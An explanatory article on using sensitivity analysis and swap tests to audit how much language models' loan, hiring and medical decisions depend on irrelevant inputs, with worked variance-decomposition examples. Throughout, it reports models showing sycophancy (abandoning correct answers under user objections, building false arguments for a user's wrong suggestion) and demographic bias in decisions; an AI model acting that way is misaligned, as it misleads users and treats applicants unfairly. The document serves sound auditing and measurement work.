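# Measuring How Much a Language Model's Decisions Depend on Inputs That Should Not Matter

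## What it means for a decision to depend on an irrelevant input

A large language model is a program that continues text. Organisations use these programs to make or prepare decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, or whether a claim is true. Only part of what a prompt contains should affect the decision. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each of its inputs. Scientists and engineers developed it for computer simulations, and auditors now use it to measure how much a language model's decisions depend on inputs that should not matter.

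Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The prompt contains the applicant's income, debts, payment history and requested amount, and the model has to answer "approve" or "refuse". An auditor sends the application under the name Thomas, then again under the name Maria. In the third prompt, the auditor changes the name back to Thomas and adds a comment from the loan officer using the system: "I think we should refuse." In the fourth, the auditor removes the comment and puts the figures in a table instead of a paragraph. The applicant's finances are identical in all four prompts.

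A factor is a feature of the prompt that the auditor deliberately varies, and its levels are the values it can take. For example, the user's stated opinion is a factor with the levels "for", "against" and "none". A swap test changes the level of one factor, keeps everything else fixed and compares the two decisions. A factor is irrelevant if it should not change the decision, according to a stated requirement for the task.

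A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore end in different answers, so a different answer after a name is changed does not prove that the name mattered. The name may also matter without changing the most probable answer. If a new name cuts the probability of "approve" from 0.9 to 0.6, an auditor who looks only at the most probable answer sees "approve" both times.

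Auditors can avoid both problems with a decision score, a number representing the model's decision. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) had models rate 1,000 loan applicants as "Good" or "Bad" credit risks. Their score is the probability of "Bad" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "Good" and "Bad". If a model gives "Good" a probability of 0.6 and "Bad" a probability of 0.2, the applicant's score is 0.25. For the same reason, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), an audit of political leanings, separates the spread in the model's own token probabilities from the shift caused by changing the prompt.

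A swap on one file shows little about other files, so auditors repeat it on many files and compute the average gap, the mean difference in the decision score between two levels of a factor. Cyberey and colleagues ran each applicant's profile with the gender given as female, male or unknown. For the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between women and men was 0.69 percentage points. When they replaced the label with first names used almost only by women or almost only by men, the gap was 4.26 points. A first name is a proxy, an input that carries information about another attribute. Because the names had a much larger effect than the gender label, an auditor who tested only the label would have concluded that gender barely affected the model's decisions.

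The average gap can also be near zero when an irrelevant input changes many individual scores. If the name Maria raises the score by 0.1 on half of the files and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average gap is zero even though every applicant's score depended on the name.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested a version of the loan case on real mortgage applications. They took 8,373 that American lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They sent each application to four open models twice, once with the recorded neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan amount and debt ratios stayed the same. The swap changed both the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, but the researchers kept relative income nearly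 constant by only accepting pairs of neighbourhoods where it differed by at most 10%. Real features often change together like this, and a swap test then measures their combined effect.

### Irrelevance comes from the task

An input is irrelevant to a decision only relative to a requirement that someone has set. OpenAI (2025) sets one in its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave. Models should uphold fairness by "ignoring irrelevant details", so a proof of the Pythagorean theorem that earns 5 out of 5 under the name Mike should also earn 5 under the name Maria. The rule against preferring people by demographic traits has an exception for distinctions that the law or the context requires, such as an age limit on a service. An applicant's age can therefore be irrelevant to one decision and settle another. Cyberey and colleagues faced a similar issue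 when they varied the patient's gender in a set of medical exam questions. They discarded every question where biological sex could affect the clinical outcome, since a changed answer there might be medically correct.

They also distinguish two kinds of requirement. Invariance requires the output to stay the same when the factor changes, or to move by less than a threshold the auditor regards as negligible. Dependence requires the output to change in a predictable way. For example, a university's admissions model should favour an applicant more as the applicant's grades improve. Testing only invariance is inadequate because a model that refuses every loan would pass.

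Invariance requirements are harder to write for the user than for the applicant. A user who mentions being a cardiologist may reasonably get a more technical explanation than one who mentions being a patient, but whether two drugs interact dangerously is the same for both. The requirement is therefore that the factual verdict stay the same, while the wording of the explanation may vary. OpenAI similarly says that the factual content of answers to objective questions should not differ with the question's phrasing, and that when users add their own stance, the model may acknowledge it or empathise with it but should not adopt it just to agree.

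Researchers use the word sycophancy for shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, when that should not count. The main difficulty is deciding when it should not count. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt written to provoke sycophancy may also introduce valid evidence, in which case a changed answer can be a rational update. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis, which is not pandering. In the loan case, "I think we should refuse" contains no new fact about the applicant, but adding "the employer told me she left in March" supplies one. *Pander Score* screens out prompts that bring in new evidence.

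They also treat instructions separately from conversation. When a loan officer asks for help drafting a refusal letter, the task often requires going along with the premise. They therefore keep only instructions where it seems clear that the model should question the premise, for example because the user's own goals depend on it being true.

An experienced officer's opinion seems to be evidence even when it comes without a reason, so a bank has to decide what it requires of the model before measuring it. If the bank wants a second opinion independent of the officer's, it should require invariance to what the officer thinks. It should not require this if it wants the model to combine the officer's judgement with the file, and in that case the same average gap would not be a defect.

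### Bias as a shift and bias as unfairness

The word "bias" has a descriptive sense and a normative one, and much confusion about audits comes from mixing them up. In the descriptive sense, a bias is a systematic shift in the decision score, which tends to move in one direction when a factor changes from one level to another. Anyone who can run the prompts can measure this shift. In the normative sense, a bias is an unfairness, so finding one requires judging whether the shift is unfair.

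An audit of hiring decisions by fourteen models shows why measuring a bias should be kept separate from judging it unfair. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that earlier models favoured White applicants, while models from 2024 onwards showed either no gap or a gap of up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. The paper judges both directions unfair, on the ground that a screener should treat people equally regardless of race. Someone who thinks employers ought to offset past disadvantage could accept all the study's measurements and still reject that conclusion. A model that scores tables higher than paragraphs is also biased in the descriptive sense, but that bias is not in itself unfair to anyone. It becomes unfair if, for example, one branch of the bank submits tables and another, in a poorer district, submits paragraphs.

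People sometimes disagree about which shift to measure. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) discusses college admissions in which men and women apply to different departments at different rates, and some departments are more competitive than others. Comparing admission rates then shows a gap between men and women even if no decision uses gender, but a swap test that changes an applicant's gender and keeps the department the same shows none. The process fails statistical parity, which requires the same distribution of outcomes for every group, but it meets a standard that forbids only the direct use of gender, and the admissions data can't settle which standard to apply.

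The same split appears in work on sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user that invites agreement, a shift in the answer towards that cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, which roughly means that agreement has displaced the model's independent assessment. A swap test can supply the cue and detect the shift, but establishing the loss also requires a standard for what the answer should have been. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports broad agreement that a model should not defer to the user on the substance of a question, whereas whether social sycophancy, such as excessive praise or validation, is acceptable depends on the context.

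### Local and global sensitivity

Local sensitivity, which a gradient measures, is how the decision score responds to a very small change around one prompt. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the factors over their whole range and attributes the resulting variation in the output to them. A swap test on a single prompt, such as replacing "Thomas" with "Maria", makes a larger change than a gradient considers, but it shares the main weakness of local methods because its result applies only to the setting in which the auditor ran it.

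Suppose the bank's model is unaffected by the applicant's name when the officer gives no opinion, but scores Maria lower when the officer has written "I think we should refuse". An auditor who swaps the names in a file without an opinion will find no effect and pass the model. But the bank's officers do type their opinions, so the decisions they get will depend on the name. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that two factors have a joint effect that their separate effects do not fully explain.

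In the mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues repeated their neighbourhood swap under different system instructions, the standing text that sets a model's role. With no special instruction, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version 12.0 percentage points more often on average. Explicitly instructing the model to disregard neighbourhood demographics cut the gap to 5.6 points. Telling it that it was a fair-lending examiner and that such influence would be illegal raised the gap to 14.1 points. No single number can describe how much the neighbourhood affects this model's decisions, because the effect varies with the system instruction, which the applicant never sees.

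Averaging over the second factor can still hide a decision's dependence on the first. Bénesse and colleagues consider an output that is the product of two protected features, such as gender and ethnicity, each coded as −1 or +1 in equal proportions and independently of the other. Changing either feature always flips the output, yet the average output is the same for both genders and for both ethnic groups. Comparing these averages therefore reveals no dependence, even though the two features together fully determine the output. A real model is unlikely to show such exact cancellation, but *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that, in language models, the interactions involving many input variables at once were the most sensitive to changes in the prompt. Single swaps are worst at finding those interactions.

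Swapping one factor at a time tests a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of factors grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* with a cube that represents three factors and has the baseline at its centre. Moving one factor at a time never leaves the ball that just fits inside the cube, which fills about half of the volume. With ten factors, the corresponding ball fills 0.25% of the space. The corners, where several factors are far from the baseline at once, stay unexplored. Similarly, ten prompt factors with two levels each make 1,024 different prompts, but swapping each factor once from a single baseline tests only eleven of them, including the baseline.

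Modellers still change one factor at a time because, as Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge, any change in the output must then come from that factor. This makes the swap test good for showing that a dependence exists, but poor for ruling one out. The auditor's own choices are also factors. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, swapped applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for the decision as a rating, as a yes or no, and as a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after statistical correction, while a candidate's place in the list had an effect comparable to or larger than that of any group. They conclude that passing an audit in one format does not establish that a model would pass in the others.

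### From simulation models to language models

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the best-known global method in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. It divides the variance of a model's output into shares that belong to single inputs and shares that belong to combinations of inputs. For most of its history it has been applied to simulation models, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) still demonstrates it on a physical model of material strength, using a fast statistical substitute fitted to 1,000 runs. Saltelli and colleagues mention in passing that a strong dependence on "an input deemed irrelevant" may expose an error in the model's concept or code, a use that anticipates the audits. In 2021 Bénesse and colleagues made the connection to algorithmic fairness explicit by showing that several standard definitions of fairness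 amount to setting particular sensitivity indices to zero. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) then proposed sensitivity analysis as a practical audit tool that measures how answers depend on each token of the prompt. By 2026 researchers were applying variance-based methods directly to language models. Cyberey and colleagues computed Sobol' indices for their credit-scoring task to check that manipulating gender had left the influence of credit history and employment intact. *Navigating the digital spectrum* divided the variance in a model's measured politics among seven factors, including the language and the phrasing of the instructions. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of models that grade texts, attributed 40.3% of the numerical sensitivity of the grades to the design of the rating scale and less than 0.1% to the prompting strategy.

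## Turning prompts into factors and answers into numbers

A sensitivity analysis can measure only the effects of factors that vary across the prompts. The study of grading models, for example, could trace 40.3% of the sensitivity to the rating scale only because it varied the scale. Before sending any prompts, the auditor has to choose which factors to vary, which levels each can take and how often each level should occur, then write the prompts and decide which number will represent the model's decision.

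### Choosing the factors

To find its factors, a bank might start by reading what its loan officers type. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) did something similar for medical diagnosis in *Green Shielding*, with help from practising physicians, and sorted their factors into three groups. Content factors change what the prompt tells the model, format factors change how the prompt presents the request, and tone factors change its emotional or personal framing. A user can usually change one of these without the others, for example by sounding anxious without reporting a new symptom.

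They avoided factors that only make sense in terms of another factor, such as how confidently a user states a mistaken belief. If an auditor varied confidence and belief independently, some prompts would have to make the user confident without giving them a belief to be confident about. An auditor can still vary confidence within the levels of a single factor. *SyPS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, has eight versions of each user's situation, including a confident one and a hedged one. In the loan case, the officer's opinion could have the levels "none", "perhaps we should refuse" and "we must refuse".

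Li and colleagues first tested GPT-4.1-mini on 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, without showing it the answer options. The model got 59.9% right. They then changed one factor at a time:

| Group | Change to the prompt | Answers whose correctness changed | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Test results and vital signs removed | 14.6% | 51.3% |
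| Content | Symptom history removed | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Content | Misleading user belief added | 31.6% | 49.2% |
| Format | Answer options shown | 28.3% | 82.1% |
| Format | User proposes an answer and asks if the model agrees | 22.3% | 76.4% |
| Tone | Urgency and anxiety added | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| Tone | Case rewritten in the first person | 15.2% | 59.6% |

Some of these factors are relevant. A model should do worse without the symptom history, because it has less evidence. The first-person rewrite should make no difference, and accuracy stayed almost the same, but 15.2% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Some of that is probably sampling noise, since the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model answer the same prompt differently each time. Accuracy is also hard to compare across formats, because picking a disease from a list is easier than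 naming one unaided.

The researchers then moved from exam questions to 2,697 questions that patients had sent to a medical consultation website. A language model rewrote each question as a neutral, third-person case description, and a second step checked each rewrite against a list of the clinical facts in the original. Across five models, the neutral versions produced shorter lists of diagnoses. A larger share of those diagnoses was plausible, but the lists missed more of the most likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones.

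In this experiment, neutralising only the content factors had little effect, and neutralising format or tone had more. The exam questions had shown the opposite order, probably because "content" meant different things in the two experiments. Changing the content of the exam questions meant deleting a whole symptom history or contradicting the model's answer, while changing the content of the patients' questions meant removing the patients' guesses and irrelevant details. Li and colleagues warn that a weak effect may only show that they worded the factor weakly.

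### How often each level occurs

The patients asked 99.6% of their questions in the first person. An auditor can copy that frequency or write half of the prompts in the first person. If the factor does not interact with others, this choice changes how much variation the factor causes but not the average gap between its two levels. If a share *p* of the prompts has one level, the rest have the other, and the decision score differs by *d* between them, the factor contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². With a gap of 0.2, an even split gives a variance of 0.01, and a split of 99.6% to 0.4% gives 0.00016, about 63 times less.

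Real frequencies suit a bank that wants to know how much of the variation in its own decisions comes from its officers' opinions, but they are a poor choice for measuring fairness. If one applicant in a hundred belongs to a minority and the model penalises every one of them, the variance due to minority status will still be tiny. Equal frequencies avoid this problem, but they describe a population of prompts that the bank will never see. Factors also tend to occur together in real prompts, as anxiety and use of the first person may, and these correlations make it harder to divide the variance among the factors.

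### Making the change

An auditor who wants to vary a person's race can state it, give the person a name that suggests it, or have another model rewrite the text in a dialect. A label such as "the user is a Black man" changes only a few words, but users rarely write anything like it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods, along with real users' earlier conversations, on requests for medical, legal and salary advice. It also reports how each model responded when asked to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from the label, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list used, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations.

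The choice of method often determined the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least two methods gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on seven models and found larger differences between groups when the prompt stated the attribute outright. An audit that only states the attribute outright may therefore overstate the gaps that users encounter in practice.

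Names signal more than the attribute an auditor wants to test. When *AgentFairBench* (2026) had models describe the names in its test, one model described 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, and another described none of them that way. People did so for 56%. A gap in decisions between such names may therefore come from race, status or how familiar the names are. To separate gender from status, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) tests gender alone with status-neutral names, then combines each gender with both high-status and low-status names. Using several names for each level, as Weeber and colleagues did with five names and several phrasings, also helps keep the result from depending on one unusual name.

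Using another model to rewrite prompts causes the most unintended changes. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano rewrite their prompts in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. The rewriting also lowered the text's reading level, and reading level by itself predicted the models' answers. OLMo-2 never guessed that the writer of a dialect prompt was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other models. It seems to have responded to the language rather than to an inferred race, although a model's stated guess about race is only indirect evidence of what it represents internally.

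The published examples from *Green Shielding* contain smaller errors. The version meant to add urgency also changes the question from "What is the most likely diagnosis?" to "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", without listing any options. The first-person version replaces "hyperlipidemia" with "high cholesterol". If such edits were common, they caused part of the effect in the table's last two rows. Both edits would pass a check for lost or added clinical facts, so auditors also need to compare the wording, length and reading level of the two versions and read a sample of the pairs themselves.

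### Control prompts

Even a carefully written template can change two things at once. SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, compares user objections raised before the model answers with those raised afterwards, and reports that the early ones sway models more. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always name an answer ("I have seen it claimed that the answer is..."), whereas the mildest late ones only tell the model that it is wrong. They added a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer made models 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to adopt it. When both objections named an answer, the early one was weaker in three of the five comparisons.

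Naming an answer also does two things. It tells the model what the user believes, and it puts the answer's label into the prompt one more time. A model might repeat a label just because it has appeared more often, which would look like sycophancy in the results. To separate the two, andrejfsantos (2025), in *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, gave Mistral 7B Instruct multiple-choice science questions with different sentences in front:

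| Added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option | 40.7% |
| The same sentence left unfinished | 74.2% |
| An unrelated text that contains a wrong option's label, such as a shop called "Answer A" | 56.3% |
| The same unrelated text with a neutral word, such as "Answer Now" | 68.3% |

The wrong opinion lowered the score by 34.3 points. The unfinished sentence lowered it by only 0.8, so the extra words by themselves hardly mattered. Repeating the label lowered it by 12.0, the difference between the last two rows. Subtracting both from 34.3 leaves 21.5 points attributable to sycophancy, less than two thirds of the original drop.

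This is a single experiment on one small, old model, so the proportions may not hold for other models. The subtraction also assumes that repeating a label has the same effect in an opinion as in a sentence about a shop. The opinion and the repetition could instead reinforce each other, or the opinion could make the repetition redundant. One of the unrelated texts also has a group of friends shouting "Answer A!", which a model could easily take as an instruction, so the 12 points may include more than the effect of repetition. Control prompts are useful whatever the exact split, because without them all 34 points would have counted as sycophancy.

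To rule out an effect of length, Gupta and colleagues used a control sentence, as long as their instruction, in which the user mentions looking at the question again that evening. Vohra and Ravikiran compared placebo groups whose names all came from the same demographic group, so any gap between them must be false. They also planted gaps of known size in their data to see if their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

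They caught a false gap in one of their own tests, which used reworded instructions. Applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5, and those with White names averaged 3.43. Their schedule had accidentally assigned the Black names to weaker applications, which had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When they assigned the names evenly and kept the rewording, Black names averaged 3.23 and White names 3.17.

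### Choosing the decision score

The simplest score is the probability of the verdict as the next token, which only works if the model begins its answer with the verdict. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first token with the written answer on opinion survey questions. For Llama-2-7B, the two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases, often because the model refused to answer or opened with a phrase such as "Sure". Llama-2-70B did much better, and these models are old, but the comparison is worth repeating on any model before an audit.

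Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, avoid the problem by reading the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice, wherever it comes in the answer. They proved that if the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the probability of a choice, averaged over many runs, equals the share of runs in which the model makes that choice. This probability also varies less from run to run than the choice itself. In a shopping task, their method needed about a twentieth as many runs as counting choices with GPT-4o, and about a sixth as many with GPT-5.2.

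A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, and these limits can create interactions. The log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have no such limits. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) uses the log-odds of "yes" against "no" as its score. Suppose the name Maria lowers the log-odds of approval by 1, and an officer's negative opinion lowers them by 3.5, whatever the name:

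| | Thomas | Maria | Gap in log-odds | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 4.0 (98.2%) | 3.0 (95.3%) | 1.0 | 2.9 points |
| "We should refuse" | 0.5 (62.2%) | −0.5 (37.8%) | 1.0 | 24.5 points |

The two factors do not interact in log-odds, but in probability the officer's opinion makes the name matter eight times as much. Probability better measures the effect on applicants, since Maria loses far more approvals when the officer objects. Log-odds are better for testing whether the model combines the two factors in some special way, but they can exaggerate trivial changes. A move from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds and affects almost no decisions.

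Auditors cannot see the probabilities of many commercial models, so they sample answers and count them. Weeber and colleagues preferred sampling even where probabilities were available, because users see answers rather than probabilities. The probabilities can change without changing a single sampled answer, so Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers per prompt, which still leaves some sampling noise.

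If the output is a letter or advice, another model usually has to rate it. Gupta and colleagues checked their judge model against four people on 48 responses, and it agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with each other. In an audit, the same irrelevant factor may also affect the judge's ratings. A judge that sees Maria's name could rate an identical letter differently. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* therefore gives its judges anonymised answers.

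Asking for a one-word answer makes scoring easier, but the instruction is part of the prompt and can change the decision. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a correct answer in 80.1% of runs when the user's objection ended with an instruction to reply with only a letter, compared with 59.5% without the instruction.

When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time the model states it. The probability of the verdict is then close to 0 or 1 and gives the auditor little more information than the answer itself. The irrelevant factor influences the verdict through the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) located the sentences that committed a reasoning model to a user's wrong suggestion, and 41% of them contained a plausible but false argument for it. The auditor therefore has to run the whole reasoning several times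 for each prompt and average the verdicts, which takes much more compute than reading one probability.

Testing a model with reasoning turned off is cheaper, but the result may not apply to a bank that leaves it on. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit on two models with reasoning turned on, and the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

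## Dividing the variance of a decision among its inputs

Once an auditor has chosen the factors, their levels and a decision score, each combination of levels gives one score. The variance of these scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely they spread. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides this variance among the factors and their interactions.

Consider a loan model whose score *Y* is the probability of "approve", and three factors with two levels each, coded as +1 and −1. The application is strong (*q* = +1) or weak (*q* = −1). The loan officer's opinion is for approval (*o* = +1) or against it (*o* = −1). The officer claims expertise, for example by mentioning twenty years in lending (*g* = +1), or makes no such claim (*g* = −1). The auditor gives both levels of each factor an equal chance and draws the factors independently, so the level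 of one gives no information about the others. Suppose the model follows this formula:

*Y* = 0.5 + 0.2*q* + 0.1*o* + 0.1*og*

The eight possible prompts then have these scores:

| Application | Expertise claimed | Opinion for | Opinion against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Strong | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weak | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

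The officer's opinion moves the score by 0.4 if the officer claims expertise and has no effect otherwise. The mean score is 0.5. Two of the eight scores differ from the mean by 0.4, four by 0.2 and two by 0, so the variance is (2 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.04)/8 = 0.06.

### Splitting the score into parts

To divide the variance, first split the score into parts that each belong to one factor or one combination of factors. Call the factors *X₁*, *X₂* and so on, and write E for an average over all the prompts. The first part is the constant E[*Y*], the overall mean. The part that belongs to *Xᵢ* alone is the mean score at each of its levels, minus the overall mean:

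*fᵢ* = E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*] − E[*Y*]

The part that belongs to a pair is whatever remains of the pair's joint effect after subtracting the separate effects:

*fᵢⱼ* = E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*] − *fᵢ* − *fⱼ* − E[*Y*]

Groups of three or more factors follow the same pattern, and all the parts add up to *Y*. The three factors in the loan example give eight parts. Four of them are zero, and the other four are the terms of the formula: the constant 0.5, the qualification part 0.2*q*, the opinion part 0.1*o* and the interaction 0.1*og*.

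Apart from the constant, every part averages to zero over any one of its own factors, which makes the parts uncorrelated. For any two different parts, at least one factor appears in one and not in the other, so their product averages to zero over that factor. For example, the product of 0.1*o* and 0.1*og* is 0.01*g*, because *o*² is always 1, and 0.01*g* averages to zero over the two levels of *g*. This argument works only if the factors are independent, since otherwise the levels of *g* would not be equally likely for every value of *o*.

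The variance of a sum of uncorrelated parts is the sum of their variances. A term that is +*c* or −*c* with equal probability has variance *c*², so the variance in the example is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, which matches the direct calculation.

### First-order and total indices

The first-order index is the share of the variance that a factor causes by itself:

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

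The mean score is 0.6 when the officer's opinion is for and 0.4 when it is against. The variance of these two means is 0.01, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.06 gives an index of 0.167 for the officer's opinion. The mean score is 0.5 at both levels of expertise, so the index for expertise is 0.

The total index also counts every interaction that involves the factor:

*STᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | all other factors)] / Var(*Y*)

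To compute a factor's total index, the auditor fixes all the other factors, measures the variance of the score when only this factor changes, averages that variance over the settings of the others, and divides by the total variance of the score. For a strong application, claiming expertise raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 when the opinion is in favour and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5 when the opinion is against. In both cases the two scores are equally likely and differ by 0.2, so their variance is 0.01. The variance is also 0.01 for weak applications, and the total variance is 0.06, so the total index of expertise is 0.01/0.06 = 0.167.

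This formula includes the right parts because the variance of *Y* equals the variance that the other factors explain, Var(E[*Y* | all others]), plus the average variance that remains once they are fixed. The first term contains every part that does not involve *Xᵢ*, so the second contains all the parts that involve *Xᵢ*.

| Factor | Average gap | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
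| Qualification | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Opinion | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.833. The remaining 0.167 is the interaction between opinion and expertise. The total indices add up to 1.167 because they include that interaction twice, once for each factor.

A first-order index of zero means only that the mean score is the same at every level of the factor. Expertise meets this condition, yet it determines whether the officer's opinion affects the score. A total index of zero is much stronger evidence that a factor has no effect. Variance is never negative, so the average in the formula can be zero only if the variance is zero at every setting of the other factors. Changing the factor then never changes the score in any combination the auditor included, though it might with levels, wordings or other factors that the auditor left out.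 In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) therefore take a large first-order index to show that an input is important and a small total index to show that it is unimportant.

A first-order index of zero can also hide unequal treatment of people. Ruess (2024) discusses a rule with three yes-or-no inputs in which the first input selects which of the other two determines the answer (*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*). For example, if the first input is gender, the rule might approve men who have a high income and women who have a long credit history. If half of the men have a high income, half of the women have a long credit history and all the inputs are independent, the approval rate is 50% for both groups, so the first-order index of gender is 0. Its total index is 0.5, because changing an applicant's gender reverses the decision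 whenever the applicant has a high income or a long credit history but not both.

The indices also predict what happens if the bank fixes a factor at one of its levels. On average, this removes the factor's first-order share of the variance. If every officer gave the same opinion, the variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.05, a reduction of 16.7%. Fixing expertise removes nothing on average, but the result depends on the level chosen. If every officer claimed expertise, the variance would rise to 0.08. If the bank deleted all such claims from the prompts, the variance would fall to 0.04 and the officer's opinion would no longer have any effect. The bank would therefore most want to control expertise, even though its first-order index is zero.

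### Why a small share can be a large gap

For a factor with two equally likely levels, both indices follow directly from swap tests. Let *d* be the change in the score in one swap test. Its value may differ from one setting of the other factors to the next. Then

*S* = (mean of *d*)² / 4Var(*Y*)  and  *ST* = (mean of *d*²) / 4Var(*Y*)

The mean of *d* is the average gap *D*, so a factor's own contribution to the variance is *D*²/4. The total index squares each gap before averaging, so opposite effects cannot cancel. In an earlier example, the name Maria raised half of the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1. Its first-order index is therefore zero, but it still contributes 0.01/4 = 0.0025 to the variance through interactions.

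An input's share of the variance depends on the square of the gap it produces, which makes small gaps look negligible. Suppose a model approves half of all applications, and one of two equally large groups has an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher than the other. The variance of a yes-or-no decision with approval rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 here. Group membership contributes 0.037²/4 = 0.00034, which is 0.14% of the variance. Yet among 10,000 applicants, one group of 5,000 would receive 185 fewer approvals than the other.

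Ruess proposes to define fairness by an upper limit on the share of variance that a sensitive input accounts for, and leaves the limit to the social context. The limit would have to be very low. Ruess also cites the American hiring guidelines, which use a ratio of 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a benchmark for discrimination. If two equally large groups have selection rates of 50% and 40%, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but group membership accounts for only 1.0% of the variance. An auditor who treated shares below 5% as negligible would therefore pass some models with ratios well below 0.8.

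The share also depends on how varied the applications are. In the loan example, strong and weak applications differ by 0.4 in their average score. An auditor could instead select applications that are nearly alike or much further apart, without changing anything about how the model responds to the officer:

| Gap between strong and weak applications | Variance of the score | Average gap due to opinion | First-order index of opinion | Total index of opinion |
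|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.2 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.182 |

The officer's opinion affects every applicant equally in all three audits. A company could make an irrelevant factor look unimportant by including more very weak and very strong applications. For the same reason, variance shares from two models are comparable only if both models received the same prompts. Even then, if an irrelevant factor has the same effect in both models, its share will be smaller in the model that separates good applications from bad ones more sharply.

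Adding levels has a similar effect. If a third level with no opinion has an average score of 0.5, the three level means are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their variance is 0.0067 instead of 0.01, although the gap between "for" and "against" is still 0.2.

The shares also depend on which score the auditor records. In the loan example, the variance of the probability is 0.06. If the auditor records a sampled "approve" or "refuse" instead, the random draw adds 0.19, which raises the variance to 0.25 and lowers the opinion's first-order share from 16.7% to 4%. A report of variance shares should therefore state the variance itself and the average gaps in the original units. The gaps also preserve the direction of an effect, which squaring removes. An auditor can also divide a quantity other than the variance. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2023) uses global sensitivity analysis to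 divide a classifier's bias among its features.

### Correlated inputs

In real applications, inputs are often correlated. Applicants with high incomes tend to live in richer neighbourhoods, and a first name usually matches the recorded gender. The parts of the score are then correlated too, and its variance includes terms that belong to two inputs at once. If the score is the sum of two inputs, its variance is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. No calculation can show which input caused the covariance term. This term can also be negative, and Owen and Prieur point out that some extensions of the decomposition to correlated inputs therefore give negative importance to an input that the function uses. That input would rank below one that the function ignores, which would get zero.

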